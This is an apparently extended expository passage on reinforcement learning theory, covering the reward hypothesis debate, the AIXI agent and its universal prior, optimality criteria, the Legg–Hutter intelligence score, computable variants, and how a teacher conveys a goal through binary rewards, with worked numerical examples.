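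The same reply applies to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which argues that biological drives do not fit into a single reward because they act as minimum requirements. The paper accepts that a single reward can handle drives whose importance merely varies with circumstances, because the state can include those circumstances. But whether an animal starves depends on how much food it actually finds, not on the expected amount, and a utility over histories can represent that.

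A penalty on variance also violates independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They note that the agent needs memory to do this, and that giving it memory solves the problem. A reward can then produce the right behaviour, but no reward can reproduce the goal's whole ranking of gambles. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, a certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, but a coin toss between them scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The designer would thus prefer a certain 1 to a gamble that never gives less than 1. This looks more like a fault in the goal than in the reward hypothesis.

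Completeness is harder to defend. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the hypothesis rules out goals involving values that nobody can compare. A designer might have no view on how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth, which is different from judging the two equally good. Residents and motorists who disagree about a car's speed may likewise have no joint preference. Somebody still has to choose a speed, but the choice need not reflect an existing preference.

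### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made the bolder proposal that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AlphaZero, a program whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost at Go, discovered openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

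Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim, which is about the abilities that result from pursuing a reward, from Sutton's hypothesis, which is about the range of goals a reward can represent. Their claim could be true even if many goals have no suitable reward. They suspect that the choice of reward matters little for intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually learn about tides, persuade people to help, and invent new technology.

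*Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) states that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover the special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes both points.

One objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights ranks some reasonable compromises first. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for quietness, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. A resident might well prefer the compromise, but if the weights add up to 1, it always gets 4, while at least one of the other routes gets 5 or more.

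Silver and colleagues could reasonably answer that a single number need not be a weighted sum. The reward for each trip could be the lower of the two scores, which gives 4 for the compromise and 0 for the others. This generally requires a reward that depends on the whole trip. Skalse and Abate proved that if the objectives are totals of Markovian rewards, a single Markovian reward can reproduce only a linear weighting of them. The theorem does not apply to Silver and colleagues, because in their definition the environment supplies the reward and its output can depend on the full history.

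This answer does not work for strict priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention. If safety comes strictly first, no number of deliveries can justify even the smallest increase in the risk of injury, which violates continuity. For a finite list of plans with known risks, a large enough penalty for injuries gives the same ranking, but the size needed depends on the smallest difference in risk between plans, which depends on the environment. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such goals. Probably few people want them, though, because a parcel robot with this priority would never leave the depot if every trip carried some risk to somebody.

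Vamplew and colleagues counter that methods for lists of rewards are more general, since a single reward is just a list with one entry. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several Markovian rewards, which have no memory, can together characterise any set of deterministic policies, while a single one cannot always do this. But an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing between lists. If that rule satisfies the four axioms, it amounts to a single utility. The disagreement is then about whether a sensible rule could violate the axioms.

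Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments seem stronger. An agent that receives separate numbers for speed and safety can learn about both, adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, and report which trade-off it made. Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent with one reward can still learn about speed and safety from its other observations. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such an agent might develop its own internal objectives, but think building them in is more practical.

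They also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The worry about powerful agents with simple goals is serious, but a reward made up of several badly chosen numbers could be as dangerous as a reward with only one.

### Finding the reward

The proofs that a reward exists come with methods for constructing it. In Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, the owner compares short histories and gambles between them, and the algorithm calculates the rewards and discounts from those comparisons. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But for an agent with a camera, like the one Hutter describes, that number is so large that no owner could make all the comparisons. A reward that depends on the whole history is even harder to construct, and Bowling and colleagues note that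 a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for their three kinds of task that either finds a suitable Markovian reward or correctly reports that none exists. The designer has to give the algorithm a complete description of the environment. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore have no suitable reward to give it.

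Goals defined over histories avoid this problem, because the same utility applies in every environment. But the owner needs preferences about every possible history before knowing which ones could occur. Even everyday comparisons can be difficult. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to assign a meaningful number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Vamplew and colleagues similarly point out that an engineer could not work out how to build a signal that produces the squirrel's behaviour just from a description of it as maximising "survival".

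It is easy to choose the wrong rewards even when the goal is simple. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to motivate herself, adds a bonus whenever she runs faster than the day before. She can collect the most bonuses by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such bonuses safely. Each state gets a score, and the bonus is the change in that score, so the runner loses as much by slowing down as she gains by speeding up again.

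## Replacing the unknown environment with a weighted set of environments

AIμ needs the true distribution μ, which designers almost never have. Hutter keeps the AIμ formula but replaces μ with a weighted average over every environment a computer program could produce. This average is the universal prior, ξ (xi), and the resulting agent is AIXI. The only assumption about the real environment is that a program can compute its behaviour, or at least its probabilities.

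### From programs to a formula

The designer first picks a reference machine, U, which amounts to picking a programming language. A possible environment is then a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. The percept includes the reward, so AIXI also starts out not knowing what earns reward. In each cycle, AIXI does the following:

1. It takes all the programs that could be the environment.
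2. It gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.
3. It runs each program on its own past actions and discards any program whose output differs from the percepts it received.
4. It plans as AIμ does, with the weighted average of the remaining programs in place of μ.

The weight of a program is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another. Equal weights would not work because there are infinitely many programs, so the total would be infinite.

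The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), illustrate the need for this preference with a typical intelligence test question. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2k, which gives 10 next, but they also fit 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. The test accepts only 10, the answer from the simpler rule, even though both rules fit the observations.

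Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In the notation used for AIμ, it is:

```
aₖ = argmax  Σ   max   Σ    …  max  Σ   (rₖ + … + rₘ) ·  Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
       aₖ    eₖ  aₖ₊₁  eₖ₊₁    aₘ   eₘ                   q
```

The last sum, which replaces μ, covers every program q that prints exactly the percepts e₁ … eₘ when it reads the actions a₁ … aₘ. These percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so the sum leaves out every program that contradicts the history. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but it would not change which action is best. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

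### An update with two surviving programs

Suppose that three short programs, of 9, 10 and 13 bits, have matched everything the parcel robot has seen. (In reality infinitely many programs would remain, most of them far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) Their weights are 1/512, 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 16 to 8 to 1. The 9-bit program predicts that nobody will answer the next door, while the other two predict that a customer will open it. A customer then opens the door.

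AIXI discards the 9-bit program. The weights of the other two stay the same, so the odds between them remain 8 to 1. Their probabilities rise from 8/25 and 1/25 to 8/9 and 1/9.

The robot now chooses between its usual route and a shortcut. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for the usual route. For the shortcut, the 10-bit program predicts 0.4 and the 13-bit program predicts 1. With one trip left, the shortcut is worth 8/9 × 0.4 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.467 on average, so the robot takes the usual route. With two trips left, it can try the shortcut and then use whichever route proved better. The second trip is then worth 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.556 on average, so the two trips total 1.02, while taking the usual route twice gives 1. The robot therefore tries the shortcut, even though the program it considers eight times as likely predicts a lower reward there than on the usual route.

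Like AIμ, AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its later reward. *From AGI to ASI* explains that it needs no bonus for novelty. It stops exploring once it is certain enough. This is efficient if the prior is good, but a poor prior can make AIXI stop exploring too early or never start.

### What AIXI learns to predict

Solomonoff's theory bounds the total prediction error when the task is only to predict each bit of an endless sequence with true distribution μ. The error in each cycle is the squared difference between the probability that ξ gives to the next bit being 0 and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors over the whole sequence is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

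If that program has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so there are on average fewer than 1,400 such forecasts, however long the sequence is. Because the sum is bounded, the errors must shrink towards zero.

Hutter extends the result to AIXI by treating the actions as extra inputs. With probability 1, ξ's predictions converge to μ's on the history the agent actually experiences. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI also learns how much reward its own policy will bring.

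To choose well, however, an agent also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose the robot looks only one trip ahead. It takes the usual route every day, receives 0.5 as predicted, and never finds out about the shortcut. Its probability for the 13-bit program stays at 1/9, even if that program is the true one and the shortcut would earn twice as much. Hutter notes that AIXI's actions would approach those of AIμ if ξ also converged for the actions not taken, but that this convergence fails in some important environments.

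### One irreversible choice, and one correct action among many

Hutter gives an example in which learning cannot help. There are two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, an agent that starts with 0 goes to "heaven" and receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, while an agent that starts with 1 goes to "hell" and always receives 0. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects. In both environments, the agent's later actions do not affect its rewards.

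An agent that knows its environment collects a total reward of m over a lifetime of m cycles. An agent that doesn't know must pick one of the actions and will collect nothing in one of the two environments. If it picks by tossing a coin, it falls short by m/2 on average in both. AIXI can do no better, though its predictions may still be excellent, because an AIXI agent in hell soon correctly predicts its rewards of 0.

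In Hutter's other example, the agent can recover from its mistakes, but only one of N possible actions ever earns a reward, so the agent has to try them one by one. Whatever order a policy uses, there is an environment in which the correct action comes last, so any policy can fail N − 1 times. If an action is a string of 20 bits, that is 1,048,575 failures. Trying the actions in random order would still lead to more than half a million failures on average.

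This environment is simple, since 20 bits are enough to identify the correct action. A predictor learning a sequence of that complexity would make at most about 20 errors. The difference arises because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas the agent learns only that the action it tried was wrong.

Hutter concludes that no useful limit on an agent's mistakes can depend on the complexity of the environment alone. He does not consider this a flaw in AIXI, because it applies to every agent that starts without knowledge of its environment. He adds that the limit becomes useful again if the percepts soon contain most of the information about the environment. For example, the agent might be given a text that mentions the correct action, leaving only a few possibilities to try.

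### What "optimal" can mean

These examples show that AIXI cannot meet the strongest standard, which is to do nearly as well as AIμ in every computable environment. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker standards.

| Standard | What a policy must do | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Earn the highest expected reward when ξ supplies the probabilities | Yes, by construction |
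| Pareto optimal | Have no rival that is at least as good in every environment and better in one | Yes, but so does every other policy |
| Self-optimising | Earn the same average reward as AIμ in the long run, throughout a class of environments | A version built for that class does, if any policy can |
| Asymptotically optimal | Eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up | Not in every computable environment |
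| Highest Legg–Hutter score | Earn the most on average over environments, with more weight on simple ones | Yes, if the score uses AIXI's reference machine |

AIXI is Bayes-optimal because it picks the action with the highest expected reward under ξ. Hutter compares this to a standard treatment of slot machines with unknown odds, in which a gambler starts by assuming that all odds are equally likely and then maximises expected winnings. Many people regard this strategy as optimal without comparing its winnings to those of a gambler who knew the odds.

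A choice can be optimal in this sense and still end in disaster. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player has noticed this and answers yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. It seems fair to judge an agent by its choice rather than its luck, but that judgement depends on how reasonable the agent's prior was.

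Every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments, so this criterion can't help choose between policies, even though it seems to avoid this dependence by comparing them in each environment separately. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved the same for every policy. If a rival is supposed to be better than a given policy, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment. For example, a robot that never leaves the depot is Pareto optimal because some computable environment rewards it for staying.

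The self-optimising standard is more demanding. Hutter showed that if any policy meets it for a class of environments, so does the AIXI-like agent that uses a mixture of just those environments. Such policies exist for slot machines, repeated games, and Markovian environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. None exists for the class of all computable environments, because that class includes the heaven and hell environments.

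Asymptotic optimality ignores losses that the agent can no longer do anything about. An agent in hell meets this standard, since every action there is equally good. In 2003 Hutter similarly proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, so that entering hell would count as one mistake. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to approach zero in every relevant environment. But in 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that in some computable environments AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. According to Leike and Hutter, this happens because an agent that discounts later rewards has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough.

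### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. They started from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is:

```
Υ(π) =  Σ  2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
        μ
```

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This limit makes discounting unnecessary. *Universal Intelligence* restricts the sum to computable environments partly because a computer could not run a test in an uncomputable one.

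The weight depends on the environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor correctly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that this gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. An agent that masters one 10-bit environment gains as much as one that masters eight 13-bit environments.

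Legg and Joel Veness argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a continuous score reveals gradual progress better than the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails. They also acknowledge that the exact score is only a theoretical definition, not suitable for testing real agents. No computer can calculate it, because it contains K.

AIXI achieves the highest possible score because the score is essentially the expected reward under ξ, which is the quantity AIXI maximises. The result is therefore not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it also requires AIXI and the score to use the same reference machine.

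### How the choice of machine can ruin the agent

The choice of reference machine hardly matters in pure prediction. Any universal machine can run programs written for another, given a translator, so switching machines changes the length of each shortest program by at most a constant. The number of prediction errors also changes by at most a constant. In his 2003 paper, Hutter wrote that AIXI depends "slightly" on the machine. In 2009 he still expected AIXI to be essentially independent of it, but noted that nobody had proved this.

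Leike and Hutter disproved this expectation by constructing universal machines that make AIXI useless. The first construction works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as switches, one per cycle. If a switch is on, the machine swaps the two actions in that cycle before it runs the rest of the program. So for every environment in which action 0 is better in some cycle, there is another of the same weight in which action 1 is better in that cycle. Learning about one switch gives the agent no information about the later ones, so it always expects the same reward from both actions. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

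This machine is clearly contrived, since its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifetime. Their "dogmatic prior" looks less odd, and it can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Suppose the policy is to stay in the depot. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the robot stays, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it leaves. They then combine this environment, ν, with ξ:

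```
ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ
```

The result still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior. Suppose ε is 0.01 and values range from 0 to 1. The robot then assigns ν a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 99%. If it leaves the depot, its expected value is at most about 0.0099, even if every other environment would give it the maximum reward. So it stays as long as it expects a value above 0.01 there. The percepts it receives in the depot are equally likely under ν and ξ, so staying there never changes the probability it assigns to ν.

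With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays out occasionally. It can also predict bits worse than a coin toss, by following a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure when predicting bits, because the threat of hell lies in the future. In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that for any reference machine used for the Legg–Hutter score, using some other machine for AIXI's prior brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy nearly the highest score.

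Leike and Hutter agree that a machine like this is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. One could also require short translators to and from some familiar language, but the result would then depend on which language is chosen, and the test may still not be strict enough. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary machine. A difference of 7 bits causes at most about 7 additional errors in prediction, but it can keep AIXI in the depot for its whole lifetime.

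Leike and Hutter's proofs undermine the idea that AIXI makes no assumptions about its environment, since a bad choice of reference machine can outweigh everything else in the formula. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory. Their proofs don't show how AIXI would behave with an everyday programming language as its reference machine.

### Agents that keep exploring

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, and with any reference machine, the agent's shortfall from the best value achievable from its current position, averaged over time, approaches zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as another option, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for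 a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

Leike and Hutter doubt that asymptotic optimality is desirable. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also become asymptotically optimal by falling into a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes a difference.

A more recent agent, AIQI, explores at random. AIXI and its earlier relatives all build a model of the environment, but much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward its actions lead to. Researchers had repeatedly asked whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, designed AIQI to settle that question.

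AIQI keeps a weighted set of predictors. Each takes the history and a possible next action and gives probabilities for the discounted reward over the next H cycles, without having to describe the environment. AIQI averages their predictions, giving more weight to predictors that have been accurate. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without any planning, but with a small probability it takes a random action instead.

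AIQI can check each prediction only H cycles after making it. Kim and Lee solve this problem by running N separate series of predictions, where N is at least H. Each series makes a prediction only every N cycles, so the result of its previous prediction is always available by the time it makes the next one.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance above zero, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within that tolerance of the best possible value. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of γ = 0.9, it is enough to explore with a probability of 1 in 1,000, predict rewards 66 cycles ahead, and use 104 series. Leike and Hutter had listed a strong guarantee of this kind as impossible, citing a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter. But according to Kim and Lee, the theorem covers only deterministic policies, such as AIXI. For any tolerance below 1/4, every deterministic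 policy fails in some environment.

The guarantee requires the set of predictors to include the correct probabilities for AIQI's own rewards. This condition is hard to satisfy because those probabilities depend on how AIQI behaves, which in turn depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee's solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. They regard the condition as standard in this field, but it means that the ideal form of AIQI, like AIXI, cannot be built.

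AIQI also differs from AIXI in how it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose AIQI watches a cautious operator drive the parcel robot. It learns how much reward each action brings if the operator keeps driving afterwards, which may be much less than AIQI could get by driving the robot itself. AIXI can learn the best policy from such a record whenever any policy can.

Constant random exploration does nothing to avoid traps. Suppose the robot always operates beside a canal, and one action would always drive it into the water. If it acts at random once in 1,000 cycles, it will almost certainly end up in the canal. From then on it may do as well as is possible from there, and so satisfy the theorem.

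### Limiting the computation

AIXI is incomputable because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has run for a long time without output will eventually print its next percept. The agent therefore cannot always tell which programs to discard. Hutter points out that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can know when it has settled.

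He first considers limiting the length and running time of the environment programs. This would make the agent computable, but the agent would still have to search through all possible futures. Hutter's guarantee would hold only relative to other agents that plan by brute force, and such agents play chess very poorly when limited to a reasonable amount of time.

His main proposal, AIXI*tl*, searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that suggests an action and also states how much reward it expects under ξ. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

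1. Before its first cycle, it goes through every possible proof up to a certain length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overstate their expected reward.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. A program that does not finish in time counts as expecting a reward of 0.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest stated reward.

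Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any program that satisfies the limits and has a short enough proof. But this compares the rewards the programs can justify, not the rewards they would collect, so a program that acts very well but cannot prove a high estimate gets no credit. AIXI*tl* may also switch to a different program every cycle, even though, as Hutter notes, it is usually hard to take over another player's strategy in the middle of a chess game. The choice of prior also matters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

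The running time in each cycle is proportional to 2^*l* · *t*. If *l* is only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the agent must run up to 10³⁰ programs per cycle. The search for proofs usually takes even longer, but the agent does it only once.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) avoids a limit on program length. It uses environment programs written in a language in which every computation ends, so the agent never waits for a program that runs forever. The agent can then calculate the value of each action to any desired precision, even with infinitely many programs. Comparing two exactly equal values could still go on forever, so Katayama adds tiny random amounts to the weights, which gives an exact tie probability zero. The agent considers only environments that such a language can express, and the calculation may still be slow.

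Practical approximations use much narrower sets of environments. In 2012 Hutter reported that one approximation had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand. These games have far fewer possible percepts than a robot with a camera does, and each has a simple score that a programmer can turn into rewards.

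## Teaching an unknown goal through the reward signal

A firm that wants its robot to make deliveries considerately has no ready-made score to give it, such as a game provides. Under Hutter's definition, the agent AIXI starts with no description of its task and has to learn from experience which actions bring reward. The firm can therefore watch the robot and send it a number as a reward, without writing down a utility function. This helps in cases like the painting example, where a person cannot state their taste but can judge each picture. Somebody still has to do the judging, and the agent has to infer the goal from those judgements.

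### One unknown instead of two

The environment programs in the AIXI formula output rewards as well as observations, so each one must specify both how the world responds to the agent and which responses earn a reward. *From AGI to ASI* calls these the dynamics and the reward function, and AIXI considers every computable combination of the two. When AIXI receives a reward or an observation, such as a camera image, it discards the programs that predicted a different one. It therefore learns the goal as part of learning to predict its next observation and reward.

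When the parcel robot was deciding whether to try a shortcut, its two remaining programs predicted different rewards. They might have modelled the road differently, with only one including a flight of steps, or the firm differently, with only one including its dislike of robots crossing lawns. AIXI does not have to distinguish these cases, because its calculation is the same in both.

According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), most work on agents that keep probabilities over models of their environment assumes that the reward function is known. Researchers regard unknown dynamics as the more interesting case, because designers can often set the reward from their knowledge of the field. The simplest model with an unknown reward function gives each state-action pair its own unknown probability of earning a reward of 1. AIXI's reward rule, by contrast, can take any computable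 form and depend on the whole history.

This generality means that the universal prior applies to goals as well as to worlds. If a rule for considerate delivery takes 20 more bits to describe than "one reward per parcel", AIXI initially assigns it about a millionth of the probability. Rewards can reverse these odds, but only where the two rules predict different rewards. If the robot never meets a wheelchair user during training, it learns nothing about how much the firm cares about blocked ramps.

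### What counts and what only informs

Hutter rewards only the agent so that people can dictate what is good. He adds that this does not stop the environment from learning, since a person can watch what the agent does and choose to treat part of it as a reward, but only the agent is forced to learn. The arrangement also does not prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent than the people who teach it.

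People can give AIXI a goal only through rewards, though they can also give it information through observations. The formula adds up only the rewards, rₖ + … + rₘ. Observations affect only the probabilities, by showing which programs fit the history. If two possible futures contain the same rewards, AIXI values them equally, even if customers thank the robot in one and lose their parcels in the other.

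An instruction such as "keep off the grass" is also an observation. AIXI follows it if the remaining programs predict that driving on the grass will reduce its reward, and otherwise ignores it. Instructions can still be very useful. Hutter says that people can present extra knowledge in any format in the first few cycles, and that AIXI will soon "understand" it if a short program can interpret it.

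In one of Hutter's examples, AIXI searches for the input that gives the lowest value of a function, and its reward is minus the value it finds. AIXI also receives the value as an observation, but this makes no difference because it only has to learn to ignore the second copy. If the value were sent only as an observation and the reward were constant, AIXI could learn everything about the function but would have no reason to prefer one input to another.

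### Eighteen objects and 64 names

Since observations can carry information about the goal, a teacher can either show the right answers or only reward them. Hutter compares the two methods for a relation R that specifies the right answers to each question. He mentions a set of 18 objects, one for each combination of two sizes, three colours and three shapes. To put numbers on his argument, suppose that each object has one correct name, chosen at random from 64. Each name takes 6 bits to specify, so the complete list takes 18 × 6 = 108 bits, and K(R) is about 108.

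A teacher who uses examples shows the agent an object together with its name. The argument that AIXI learns quickly this way has three steps:

1. The short programs that predict the examples well have to contain R, whether or not the agent receives any rewards.
2. When the teacher shows an object without a name, such a program needs only a short addition, namely that giving the name listed in R earns a reward.
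3. The length of this addition does not depend on the size of R, so rewards only have to teach the agent to "answer as shown".

Each new example conveys 6 bits, and 18 examples complete the list. If the teacher picks objects at random and sometimes repeats one, showing all 18 takes about 63 examples on average, which is still well below 108.

A teacher who uses only rewards shows the objects without their names and sends a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. The observations now contain no information about the names, so the rewards have to convey all 108 bits. A binary reward conveys at most 1 bit, which gives Hutter's minimum of K(R) cycles. He notes that the real number is often much larger, because the agent earns very few rewards at first. A blind guess is right only once in 64 times, and the agent learns little from a 0 that it expected anyway. On average, the first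 guess yields:

```
(1/64) · log₂ 64 + (63/64) · log₂ (64/63) ≈ 0.12 bits
```

An agent that tries the names in turn needs 32.5 tries per object on average, or 585 for all 18.

Hutter offers this argument as motivation, not as a proof, and he assumes a good teacher whose examples are never wrong. The short addition may also be hard to find. If it is 10 bits long, a blind search might have to try about 1,000 alternatives. But that number does not grow with the number of objects, so the advantage of examples increases as the list gets longer.

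Random names are also the hardest case. If each name had one syllable for size, one for colour and one for shape, R would have a much shorter description. Three well-chosen examples would contain every syllable, and the agent could work out the names of the other 15 objects from them.

### Do the bits matter in practice?

Developers of language models first train a model to predict large amounts of text, and later reward it for successful answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why the success of the second stage is puzzling. In the first stage, the model learns something from every token (a word or part of a word). In the second, it may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single number, which often indicates only success or failure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for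 Frontier Models* estimates that long tasks may provide less than 1 bit of information per million generated tokens.

Hutter's argument suggests that if a language model has already learned most of what it needs from text, the rewards may only have to teach it which of its abilities to use. This would partly explain how a few bits of reward information could have a large effect, though the argument applies only by analogy because language models are not AIXI.

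*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that only some of the bits in a demonstration are relevant to the task. In the naming example all 6 bits are relevant, but a person's solution to a mathematics problem also contains their choice of words and layout. A model that learns to imitate the solution isn't told which features matter. When a model learns from rewards, all the relevant information is in the reward, and over many attempts only the relevant features correlate with success.

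The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a pupil who learns only from a teacher's examples cannot surpass the teacher, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. AIXI can learn from examples without being limited by them, because it uses them as information but maximizes only reward. Hutter considers it impractical to teach chess by only rewarding wins. He suggests first showing the agent sensible moves from sample games, then asking it for a move and evaluating the answer. AIXI will depart from the examples when it expects another move to win more often, provided the final reward depends on winning. If the reward instead depends on the teacher's opinion of each move, the teacher's understanding of chess is again the limit.

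### Rewarding the better half

Hutter advises starting with simple tasks and rewarding roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, so that the reward conveys as much information as possible. A binary reward conveys a full bit on average only when the agent considers both values equally likely. If the agent expects a 1 with a probability of 90%, the reward conveys an average of 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. Rewarding nearly every output is therefore as uninformative as rewarding almost none. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise describes 50% as the ideal success rate for training language models.

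With the 18 objects, a teacher can follow this advice by putting the 64 names in alphabetical order. On the first try, the teacher rewards any name in the same half of the list as the correct one. To earn a reward, the second try must be in the correct quarter, the third in the correct eighth, and so on. If the agent knows the scheme, each reward halves the number of possible names, and six tries identify the right one. All 18 objects then take 108 tries, the minimum, instead of about 585.

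To get this speed, the teacher has to reward wrong answers along the way. An agent that does not know the scheme has to infer it from the same rewards, and if the teacher stops after the first round, the agent may conclude that any name from the right half of the alphabet is correct. Also, if the standard keeps rising so that the teacher always rewards the better half of the agent's recent work, an agent that stays mediocre earns about as much in the long run as one that has become excellent. So the advice seems best suited to a training period, after which the teacher should settle on a fixed standard.

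### How many different rewards are needed

The teacher also has to decide which numbers the reward can take. Hutter suggests that 0 and 1 might be enough, even for an agent with a video camera. A teacher who wants to grade deliveries by degrees, on a scale from 0 to 1, can use the grade as the probability of sending a 1. For a grade of 0.7, the teacher sends a 1 with a probability of 70% and a 0 otherwise. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) uses this method and notes that the average reward equals the grade, so a policy that maximises the chance of a 1 also maximises the expected grade.

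*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that binary rewards can exactly replace graded ones in environments where past rewards do not affect what happens next, apart from what the observations already show. These include Markovian environments, even when the agent sees only part of the current state. Each such environment has a binary version that gives the same value to every policy that does not itself depend on past rewards.

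Replacing the original reward with a binary signal can fail when the reward also serves as a message. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1. After a 0, every later reward is 1. After a ½, two thirds of the later rewards are 1 on average, and after a 1, one third are. A binary signal has only two values, so at least two of these three situations will look the same to the agent. The teacher could avoid this by repeating the original reward in the observation.

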